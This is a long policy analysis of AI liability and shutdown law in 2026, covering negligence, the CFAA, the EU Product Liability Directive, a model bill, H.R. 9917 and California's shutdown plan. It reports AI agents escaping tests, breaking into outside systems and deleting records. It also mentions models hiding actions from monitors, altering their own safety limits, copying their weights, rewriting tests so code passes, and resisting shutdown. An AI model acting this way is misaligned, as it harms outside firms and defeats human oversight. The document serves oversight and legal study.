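US law imposes strict liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Ryan Calo doubts that courts would extend it to AI. An agent that pays invoices is hard to compare with blasting, but the case for strict liability is stronger when a model with reduced safeguards is tested on its ability to break into computers.

Even after a favourable ruling, the developer could object that the loss was purely financial, because strict liability for dangerous activities traditionally covers harm to people, land and physical property. For a firm whose only loss is an investigator's bill, the type of loss may matter more than whether it must prove fault, which is the focus of debates about AI liability.

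#### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress wrote against hacking, defines loss to include any reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring data or systems, as well as revenue lost because of an interruption of service. A victim with losses of at least $5,000 within a year can bring a civil claim. The wholesaler's full $2 million could qualify, including the overtime if the wholesaler keeps good records of it.

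The obstacle is that the relevant offences under the Act require someone to intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. The developer did not intend its model to enter the wholesaler's systems, and the business wanted its agent only to pay some invoices. The agent may have pursued the access deliberately, in an ordinary sense of the word, but it is not a legal person. The wholesaler would have to persuade a court to attribute the agent's conduct to the company that ran it, as courts attribute an employee's conduct to an employer, and then to treat that as the company's intent. The Act also bars civil claims for negligent software design, which is the most natural description of what the developer did wrong.

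Suppose, however, that the wholesaler warns the developer at 10 a.m. that the developer's model is inside the wholesaler's computers, and the developer confirms this but leaves the agent running until the evening. The developer can no longer say that the access was an accident. A court might still hold that knowing about an intrusion differs from intending it, but the argument for intent is much stronger for the hours after 10 a.m. than for those before. The Act therefore gives a developer some reason to halt its agent once it knows of an intrusion, but also a reason to avoid looking closely for one.

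California's computer-crime statute gives a similar civil claim to people who suffer damage or loss. It expressly allows an owner to recover the reasonable cost of verifying whether anyone has altered or deleted its data, which would help the many firms that check their systems and find nothing. But it too requires the defendant to have acted knowingly.

#### The EU's Product Liability Directive

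The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, improves the position of injured consumers. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it doesn't, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

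If the wholesaler were in Lyon, it would still recover none of its $2 million under the directive. Only individuals can claim, and the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It also excludes property that people use exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data they use professionally. If an agent infected a warehouse manager's laptop and destroyed her files, she could claim for her family photographs but not for her stock lists.

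Another gap in the directive is that a manufacturer has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This gap would have applied to both of OpenAI's incidents, because the agents that entered Hugging Face's systems and the Medicare portal were part of internal tests and training. OpenAI could have argued that its unreleased models were not yet products in the directive's sense, even if an individual had suffered harm that the directive covers.

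The wholesaler's prospects would vary with the facts.

| Legal route | Agent copies files only | Agent also deletes stock records | Developer knows but leaves it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Weak, except perhaps for the rebuilt servers | Better, if the court treats records as property | Fault is easy to prove, but the loss may still be purely financial |
| Strict liability | Weak | Slightly better, but courts are unlikely to apply it | Makes little difference |
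| CFAA | Weak, because nobody intended the access | Equally weak | Arguable for costs that follow the warning |
| EU directive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design and training, and that the law already treats comparable risks, such as storing explosives, as abnormally dangerous.

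The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Liability would begin at any one of four levels of harm, from a single event or over any twelve months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury to at least 500
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Under the bill, only the companies that train or control such models would be liable, while business customers, hosts and users would be exempt. If several developers contributed to a model, a victim could recover the full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost according to their share in causing the harm. The bill would void contracts that make others indemnify the developer. Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and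 developers could not force them into arbitration.

The bill also addresses the argument about intent that creates difficulty under the CFAA. A developer could not defend itself by claiming that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. The bill does not seem to require that the developer has sold the model, so it would probably cover an internal test that ended in catastrophe.

#### Objections and replies

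The wholesaler's $2 million is one five-hundredth of the bill's $1 billion threshold for property damage, so an obvious objection is that the threshold is too high. Because the bill measures harm over twelve months, 500 similar firms might reach it together, but a court would first have to accept that investigators' fees are property damage. Neither the Hugging Face nor the Medicare incident came near the threshold. The Institute can fairly reply that its bill is about catastrophes and leaves negligence and other existing claims in place. That is a reasonable choice for a bill on mass casualties, but it doesn't solve the problems ordinary victims already have.

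Developers would object to paying for harm they could not prevent. For example, a customer might connect a model to a chemical plant against all advice, and the developer would be liable while the customer was exempt. The Institute answers that customers have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. That supports exempting customers when the model is faulty, but much less so when they act recklessly. Since the bill preserves negligence claims, a victim could presumably still sue a reckless customer, but would have little reason to if the developer were richer and strictly liable. The customer would then have less reason to be careful. A better bill would let the developer recover part of the damages from a customer who was clearly at fault.

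The same complaint is stronger when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version, though it could not recall any of them. The Institute would say that the developer chose to publish the weights and should think about recall when making that choice. Such liability would make developers more cautious about publishing weights, but it could not make them halt a model afterwards.

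Developers may also be unable to pay for the harm, and Curl and Rozenshtein's point about such defendants applies strongly to disasters costing billions. The Institute describes the potential harm as greater than any victim, business customer or insurer could absorb. Its summary lists no duty to hold insurance or reserves, so the most serious cases could bankrupt the developer and leave many creditors without full payment. Strict liability would still influence a developer with a great deal to lose, but liability beyond the company's total value would have no further effect on it.

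The threshold also affects when a developer would want to halt. Suppose agents have caused $900 million in property damage and are adding $50 million an hour. The developer has two hours before strict liability applies, and so has a strong reason to stop at once. At $5 million in damage, the threshold is too far off to matter, and the developer's decision depends on how much it fears negligence claims. The bill's added incentive to halt would therefore be strongest late in a disaster, or at the start of one that was clearly going to be enormous.

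### What insurers cover

The wholesaler may recover its money fastest from its own insurer. A typical cyber policy pays for investigators, legal advice and system restoration after unauthorised access, whether or not anyone was at fault. If the wholesaler has such a policy with a $100,000 deductible, it could recover up to $1.9 million without suing anybody. The insurer may dispute overtime, since some policies don't cover the insured firm's ordinary wages.

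The insurer can then usually take over the wholesaler's legal claim and pursue the developer. It would face the same obstacles in court, but it is better placed to litigate than a 200-person company because it can spread legal costs over many similar claims and would benefit from a ruling that helps with later ones. If courts do settle whether response costs are recoverable, they may well do so in a case brought by an insurer.

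Liability insurance, which pays for harm that the policyholder causes to others, is becoming less certain to cover harm caused by AI. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, introduced clauses for January 2026 that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude claims arising from generative AI. A small business that runs an agent may therefore discover, after the agent has broken into somebody's computers, that its policy does not cover the harm. Many general liability policies already exclude the loss of electronic data.

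Insurers have good reason to be wary, since one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. An insurer willing to take the risk could, for example, ask for proof that the business can shut down its agent at night and that someone will answer the telephone. It could also reduce the payout if the business kept the agent running after a warning. Such conditions would give small operators a more immediate reason to halt their agents than a lawsuit several years away.

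### Costs after a refusal to suspend

Nobody had ordered OpenAI to suspend a service when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems or the Medicare portal, so neither dispute tests what a company would owe for refusing such an order. California's two claims concern testing and public statements. The Future of Life Institute's proposed liability depends on the scale of the harm, and its summary does not mention suspension orders. The articles that let authorities in the EU, Korea, Vietnam and China suspend an AI service give injured third parties no claim for costs caused by a refusal. The EU's AI Office can bill an operator, but only for the office's own costs.

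The nearest models come from older law: CERCLA's punitive damages for refusing a clean-up order, and the Restatement's rule on carelessly executed recalls.

Without a special statute, an order would help the wholesaler mainly as evidence. A developer that ignored a lawful order would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care afterwards, or that the later access was unintended. But the wholesaler could prove fault and still lose its negligence claim, because the order would not turn a financial loss into property damage.

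A legislature could remove that obstacle by making an operator pay outsiders' reasonable response costs from the moment it refuses an order. This might cover only part of the wholesaler's $2 million, because once the agent has been inside its computers, the wholesaler needs investigators whether the developer halts the agent at noon or at midnight. Perhaps $400,000 would result from the delay. If the developer also had to pay damages of three times that sum, the maximum under CERCLA, it would owe the wholesaler $1.6 million in total, and similar amounts to every other firm its agents had entered that afternoon.

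## July to December 2026: bills that would let governments order a shutdown

An operator can owe damages for refusing an order only if a law lets an official give one. No US statute written for AI did so in 2026, so Lutnick had to use export controls in June. A bill proposed in Congress in the second half of the year would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large AI company to halt or limit a model, and a plan from California's governor in the same period would give the state a similar power. Neither had become law by the end of November.

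### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July. OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response. But the text Lieu posted, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is date-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the intrusion public. The drafters were probably not thinking about a company's own test going wrong, which may be why the bill fits that incident rather badly.

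#### Which companies it covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

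The revenue condition leaves out a start-up in its first year of sales, even if its model is dangerous. It may also leave out new models from established companies. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If the condition applies to each model separately, Fable 5 would have fallen outside the bill until January 2027 at the earliest. A court would more likely add up the company's revenue from all its large models, but the drafters could remove the doubt with a few words.

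A software company that earns $600 million from a product built on another company's model would seem to qualify too. It could switch off its own product but not the underlying model. Likewise, a developer could stop its model but not a customer's program that keeps running without it. The bill gives every covered company the same duties, regardless of which systems it can shut down.

These thresholds might change soon, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of a covered company and a covered system within ninety days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm, and would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the capabilities of the systems, and how developers release their weights. SB 1047 would have let a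 state agency change only the thresholds for computing operations. H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary much broader power, including the ability to bring in smaller developers or exempt large ones through the annual update.

#### What a company must be able to do

The Secretary would also have ninety days to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the system from producing output
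- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The power to suspend particular accounts is an improvement on SB 1047, which would have provided only for a full shutdown. In the earlier example, the developer would have to be able to cut off the forty accounts without affecting the others. Either the company or the Secretary could identify an account as a risk, and a breach of the company's own terms of service would be enough reason to do so.

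The bill requires the Secretary only to consider measures milder than a shutdown. When writing the rule, the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. After considering these points, the Secretary could comply with the bill without requiring any backups, even for hospitals.

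The department would have 90 days to issue the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down. Companies might therefore have to build the switch three months before they saw the government's advice on how to do it.

#### When the Secretary could give an order

The Secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill defines four kinds of incident:

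- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- People lose control of the system, meaning that it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

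Examples of lost control include a system disobeying its operator while running critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, or obtaining its own weights without permission.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the power as one to act "after catastrophic incidents", but only one of the four kinds of incident requires any damage. This makes the bill more useful than the headline suggests. The Secretary would still have to wait for an incident, but a system caught hiding from its monitors would count even before it had hurt anyone.

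Read literally, the definition of lost control could cover a model that pursues an unintended goal, which large models do fairly often. For example, a coding agent that cannot fix a program may rewrite the test so that the program passes. The Secretary could then order the agent's developer to act. The proportionality requirement would limit what the Secretary could order, but not whether the Secretary could issue an order.

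In another respect the definition may be too narrow, because it depends on the system's goal and may not cover its methods. Suppose the customer wanted an invoice paid, and one of the forty agents broke into a supplier's computers to pay it. The Secretary would have to argue that the break-in was an unintended goal, or that the agent had overridden a safety restriction to get in.

Deliberate misuse fits the bill's trigger even less well. If the forty customers were criminals who had told their agents to delete other firms' records, the agents would be doing what their operators intended but not what the developer intended. The bill refers to the "developer or operator" and does not cover cases where their intentions differ. The outside firms would lose their records either way. A trigger based on what a system is doing to other people would avoid the question of whose intentions count.

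#### After the order

The company would have to preserve the system's weights and telemetry (the automatic records of what it did), tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then have to verify this by audit, inspection or forensic review, and report to Congress. The laws in force in Europe and Asia require much less.

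Preserved records could help outside firms prove which agents entered their computers. But the firms could not get those records from the government because, under the bill, federal and state disclosure laws would not apply to non-public information that companies submit. A firm would have to sue, then request the records during the lawsuit.

A company that objected to the order could petition the Secretary within forty-eight hours. The order would stay in force while the Secretary considered the petition, and if the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as refused. A company that received an order at noon on Monday and petitioned at noon on Wednesday might wait until the following Monday for an answer. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within sixty days. The bill does not clearly require it to petition the Secretary first, so it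 could perhaps go to court on the first day and ask the judges to suspend the order.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's general rules and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The department would first have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The higher maximum would apply both to the halt and to the duties that accompany an order, so a company that stopped its model promptly but deleted the telemetry could still face it. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court for relief, which would matter more than a fine while a dangerous model was still running.

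The exception for technical defects could undo much of this. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within thirty days of discovering it. If the Secretary orders a halt and the company's shutdown mechanism fails, the company could repair it on day twenty-nine and argue that it never broke the law. The exception makes sense for a late form or a gap in the records, but in a failed shutdown it would excuse the failure that the Act exists to prevent. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the exception.

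#### What the bill leaves out

H.R. 9917 provides no compensation for a company that receives a mistaken order or for its customers. It contains no safe harbour, although most developers' standard terms would protect them anyway because they permit suspensions required by law. A developer that had promised a large customer uninterrupted service would have less protection. The bill also gives outside firms no way to recover what an incident costs them.

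It also does not explain how an order ends. The company could argue that an order which outlasts the danger is no longer proportionate, but it must petition within forty-eight hours of the date of the order. A company that repaired the fault three weeks later would have no statutory right to ask the Secretary to reconsider. Anthropic was in a similar position in June.

### Would it have applied to the July intrusion?

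The intrusion began during an internal evaluation, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). This is a problem for the bill, which covers only incidents that take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, and the bill defines it as testing in a controlled environment.

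OpenAI could have argued that its agents were taking a structured test from beginning to end. The Secretary could have answered that the environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the internet, and that Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. That answer is good for red-teaming but weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. The purpose of the exclusion favours the Secretary. Companies need to provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every instance as an emergency, but that is no reason to exclude damage to third parties.

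OpenAI's second argument would have been that nobody outside the company could use the internal research model that was mainly responsible. OpenAI would surely qualify as a covered company through ChatGPT, and a research model counts as a covered system if it cost enough to develop. But the bill covers only companies that make "such technology" available to others. If that phrase means the particular system, an unreleased model falls outside the bill however much damage it does.

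Even under a favourable reading, an order would have come too late to stop the agents. Hugging Face had already stopped them when OpenAI worked out whose they were, and OpenAI would then have had fifteen days to report the incident. An order could still have restricted the research model or the next round of tests, and that restriction might have been worthwhile.

Oddly, the bill might apply more easily to the much less harmful escape that California's attorney general alleges took place on 20 September, because it began in a training run, and training may not count as testing. Congress could fix most of this problem by limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test environment.

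### California's plan for an emergency order

Governor Newsom vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order asking two state agencies to recommend one, among other changes. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the change of mind to growing public alarm after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations.

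The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared on 16 November. The California Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's Office of Emergency Services and outside experts, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a summary of an Anadolu Agency story by the Ukrainian outlet UA.News. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) names four of the experts: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

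#### The trigger and the conditions

State officials could order a company to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would take effect at once. The company could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but would have to obey in the meantime. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate what had happened and update its safety guidance.

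A further condition is that the state would step in only if the company could not or would not contain the danger itself. This keeps the decision with the party that knows the system best. It also gives the company a reason to act before the state does, because if it blocks the forty accounts within minutes, it can choose its own method and avoid an order.

The difficulty is deciding when a company "will not" act. A developer that answered every call by promising a fix within the hour could delay an order for most of a day while its agents kept deleting records. Legislators could solve this by setting a deadline, perhaps an hour from the state's first warning, after which the state could act without proving bad faith.

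If the company "cannot" act, ordering it to do so would achieve nothing, and somebody else has to stop the model. This is probably the best reason to involve the model's host. Under the proposal, developers would prepare their containment protocols with cloud providers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. A host that has agreed in advance which machines to shut down, and in what order, can respond in minutes. Internet and power companies could also isolate a data centre, but they would cut off every other customer in the building, so it makes sense to ask them last.

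#### A shutdown plan that somebody has tested

Al Bayan says the protocol would cover stopping training runs, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems, with a full shutdown as the last resort. Independent technical bodies would test the procedures periodically to check, among other things, that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.

Testing in advance is the main practical advantage over H.R. 9917, under which the government verifies a halt only after ordering one. A company that finds a faulty switch in a drill has time to repair it. But the value of a drill depends on the tester. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The panel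 therefore recommends that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, which now hire their own. A shutdown drill should be harder to fudge than most safety evaluations, because any observer can see whether the model stopped on time.

Companies would also have to report most serious incidents to the state within forty-eight hours, down from fifteen days, though the limit for imminent catastrophic risks would stay at twenty-four hours. They would have to report a wider range of incidents as well. According to CalMatters, California's SB 53 currently requires reports only of incidents that involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the recent break-ins may not have qualified.

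#### Models that no customer uses

The recommendations cover more of a company's internal work than H.R. 9917 does. Independent testing would apply during training and development as well as after release. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

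California's plan would therefore suit the July intrusion better than the federal bill, since it does not depend on whether anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. Even so, an order would have been unlikely. State law currently defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill more than fifty people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage, and the agents at Hugging Face did nothing on that scale. Officials could have cited a loss of human control, but the condition that the company "cannot or will not" act would probably have ruled out an order, since nobody has suggested that OpenAI refused to contain its agents once it knew what they were doing. The monitoring, the drills and the shorter reporting deadline would have helped more in July than the emergency power.

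The report does not solve the problem of model weights that other people are already running. According to Al Bayan, it acknowledges that disabling models on independent outside servers is difficult. Press accounts of the recommendations mention neither a safe harbour for companies that obey nor compensation for their customers.

#### The race to pass a bill

The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts on them. On 23 November Newsom announced that his administration had drafted a bill and wanted it passed within thirty days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*).

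The calendar makes that difficult. Legislators return on 7 December. In a regular session, California's constitution bars them from acting on most bills until the thirty-first day after introduction, unless three-quarters of the house concerned waives the wait. Without a waiver, the wait for a bill introduced on the first day would end on 7 January, three days after Newsom's term does. A special session would avoid the delay, and Newsom had already floated one in September.

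If he runs out of time, the plan will probably continue under his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law". H.R. 9917 is less secure because it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. CalMatters reports that Scott Wiener, a California state senator who has just won a seat in Congress, has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

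### The two designs side by side

| | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | State officials |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or a serious risk of losing human control |
| Does the company get to act first? | Not necessarily | Yes, the state acts only if the company cannot or will not |
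| Choice of measure | Proportionate to the incident | The least restrictive that removes the threat |
| Effect of a challenge | A petition to the Secretary does not pause the order | The company must obey unless a court grants an injunction |
| End of the order | No rule | Once the imminent danger has passed |
| Checking the shutdown | By the government, after an order | By independent testers, at regular intervals |
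| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophic risk |

California's design is better on most of these points, particularly on how an order ends. The federal trigger's one advantage is that officials could act on a clear warning sign without having to show that a catastrophe was near. A good statute would probably combine a more tightly worded version of the federal list of warning signs with California's limits on what officials may do about them.

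### Australia's planned regulator

In November 2026, two months after learning of the Medicare intrusion, the Australian government decided to create a regulator for AI. The decision alone does not let anyone halt a service, because an Australian agency needs a statute to compel a private company to act.

A duty to report incidents to the new body could have alerted the government to the Medicare intrusion sooner. A power to halt would be harder to use. The regulator could stop a company from selling a service to Australians, much as Italy did with ChatGPT, but if a foreign developer was running an agent on machines abroad, the regulator would need the developer's cooperation or help from the authorities there. OpenAI, which has customers in Australia and apologised twice, would very likely cooperate, but a developer with no business in the country would have less reason to.

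### Could Washington block a Californian shutdown law?

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge some of those laws in court, and it threatens to cut federal grants to states with "onerous" AI laws. California Governor Gavin Newsom called the order a con. His state had $1.8 billion in broadband funding at stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump signs order to limit state AI regulations* (2025).

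An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Federal law would pre-empt (override) the statute only if Congress passed a new act or the statute conflicted with an existing federal law. San Jose Inside's *Trump’s New Order Against State AI Regulations Hits CA Efforts* reports that Congress failed twice in 2025 to pass a law blocking state AI regulation. The administration's order also called for a model federal law that would override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as children's safety and data-centre infrastructure. The exceptions listed in the article do not include emergency shutdowns. H.R. 9917 has no clause overriding state shutdown laws, so a company might have to answer to both the federal and state governments under that bill.

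A company could also argue that a state order interferes too much with commerce in the rest of the country. The Supreme Court made such arguments harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farmers affected were in other states. But that law governed sales inside California, whereas an order to switch off a model would also stop it outside California unless officials limited the order to Californian users. A limited order would be easier to defend in court but much less useful, because an agent working for a firm in Texas could still break into a computer in Sacramento.

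### Objections and the sponsors' replies

#### Misuse of the power

Curl and Rozenshtein's warning that officials could use such powers against disfavoured companies applies with some force to H.R. 9917. The Secretary must consult two officials, but the President can dismiss both, and neither can veto an order. The Secretary must also report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The definition of lost control could cover something that happens at nearly every large developer, so a Secretary who wanted a pretext could find one quickly.

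Lieu wants the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The best argument for this is that officials already shut down two models in June with almost no process. Under H.R. 9917, Lutnick's colleagues would have had to identify a covered incident, and a weakness that researchers found in Fable 5's filters would probably not have qualified. That is a sound argument for a statute, as long as the statute replaces the improvised powers. But H.R. 9917 would leave the Commerce Department's export controls unchanged, so an official who could not meet the new test could still send a letter under those controls.

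#### A false sense of security

Newsom objected that SB 1047 left out smaller models. The same objection applies to H.R. 9917 and to his own plan, which mainly covers large developers. Neither proposal would make it possible to recall model weights that have already been published.

Rep. Ted Lieu's office responds in a press release that no law currently guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down at all. A partial remedy is still worth having if officials remember its limits. A government that believes it has an off-switch may let companies release models it would otherwise have held back. Regular drills offer some protection against this by showing officials what the switch can't shut down.

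#### Speech

The free-speech objections to the June order would apply to any order against a whole model. Courts are more tolerant of a restriction that targets harmful conduct and burdens little speech. California's requirement to use the least restrictive measure would push officials towards orders of that kind. The federal requirement that an order be "proportionate" would do so less strongly, because an official could call a full shutdown proportionate to a serious incident even if blocking forty accounts would have been enough.

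#### Businesses that depend on the model

TechRepublic raises the concern that businesses might lose a model they rely on without warning. Supporters of the bill tend to answer with comparisons. In the sponsors' press release, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that developers able to stop their agents will win customers. In Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), Parag Amin, a lawyer, compares a required kill switch to a required fire extinguisher.

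Both comparisons are good arguments for making companies build the switch, and TechTarget reports that some businesses already ask AI suppliers for similar capabilities in their contracts. But the dispute is mostly about letting someone other than the company decide when to use the switch. Neither comparison helps with that, because a driver decides when to brake and a building's owner decides when to pick up the extinguisher.

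The effect of a shutdown on the businesses in the earlier example depends on how much warning they get and whether they have anything to switch to. H.R. 9917 would require the developer to notify them only after the order has arrived, when a firm with no backup can do little for its suppliers. Requiring developers to agree on a fallback with essential customers before an emergency would cost more, but officials would be more willing to order a shutdown if they knew that a hospital, for example, could switch to an older model.

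## What incident records show about stopping harmful AI systems

H.R. 9917 and California's plan would each provide a legal power to order a halt and require a technical means of carrying it out. In a study published in autumn 2026, Perez examined about 1,400 recorded incidents of harm involving AI to try to find out which of the two had been missing. Usually it was the legal power, but in incidents involving agents or physical harm, it was more often the technical means.

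### How the study worked

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses that would not have happened without an AI system. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then coded the other 1,400 independently of each other. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

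For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and placed the feasibility of a stop on a four-point scale:

- A stop was available and someone used it.
- A stop was available but nobody used it.
- A stop was possible but absent, because either the technology or the legal authority did not exist.
- No stop was feasible even in principle.

Perez fixed the coding rules before the two models began coding. After both had finished, he looked at a preview of 200 incidents, then registered his procedure for settling the models' disagreements before applying it to the whole set. This is a little weaker than fixing everything at the start, but he partly made up for it by resolving most of the remaining close calls against his own argument.

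### What stopped the systems, and what didn't

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80 per cent. In 340 of these, a way to stop it was available but unused. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but did not: legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. There were no incidents in which stopping the system was impossible even in principle.

COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of missing authority. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years after critics documented errors and racial bias. Switching it off would have been easy, but the judges who heard challenges to its use did not halt it, and no other institution had the job of doing so. A fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white lorry, killing the car's driver, is an example of missing technology.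 The car's cameras did not distinguish the lorry from a bright sky, and no system then existed that would have detected the hazard and braked in time.

It is often hard to tell whether a stop was available but unused or did not exist, as when a company could have switched off its own system but nobody could make it do so. The two models classified 273 of the 972 incidents differently on this point. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, which lowered his figure for missing authority.

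Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 | 13% |

The automatic cut-off, which is closest to what most people imagine as a kill switch, was the least common way of stopping a system. Companies stopped systems themselves more often than regulators ordered them to, although they did so in only 6 per cent of the 1,213 incidents. Of the court orders, 28 rested on public law and 13 on private claims such as tort or contract. Lawsuits of the kind an injured business might bring therefore stopped very few systems, though they may have led companies to withdraw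 others.

Perez does not define a stop entirely consistently. He excludes withdrawals that come after the harm is complete. For example, he records no stop in the 2016 case of a security robot that ran into a small child at a Silicon Valley shopping mall, although the mall withdrew its robots within days. Yet he counts Uber's decision to suspend its driverless tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. He would have recorded more stops under a looser definition.

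### Why the answer changes for agents

The next table sorts the same 632 incidents twice, by type of harm and then by how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System that only returns output or reacts | 467 | 71 | 87% |
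| System that assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Technology was missing in 30 of the 35 agentic cases. But Perez uses "agentic" for any system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, which includes driverless cars. Of the 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. A suspension statute can't provide the better sensors needed in a car that fails to detect a pedestrian. Six cases are far too few to show whether developers generally lack the means to halt software agents like those in the forty accounts.

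The figures for physical harm are also mixed. Eighteen of the 51 cases with missing technology involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly related to self-harm or bad medical advice.

Of the 120 incidents involving agents, 38 (32 per cent) ended in a stop, compared with 18 per cent of incidents involving the least autonomous systems. Technology or authority was missing in 35 of the 82 agentic incidents that did not end in a stop. By subtraction, somebody had a way to stop the system in the other 47 and did not use it. These make up 57 per cent of the agentic incidents without a stop, compared with 26 per cent for the least autonomous systems. Adding more ways to stop the systems would have done little in those 47 cases unless someone had also noticed the danger in time and been willing to act.

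Some models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments, but Perez found only two recorded incidents that resembled this.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

The database contains only reported incidents. If a developer blocks a dangerous agent before it does damage, there may be nothing to report, so the true share of stops is probably higher than 20 per cent. Public harms such as deepfakes also attract more reports than faults inside one company's software. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, when businesses ran far fewer agents.

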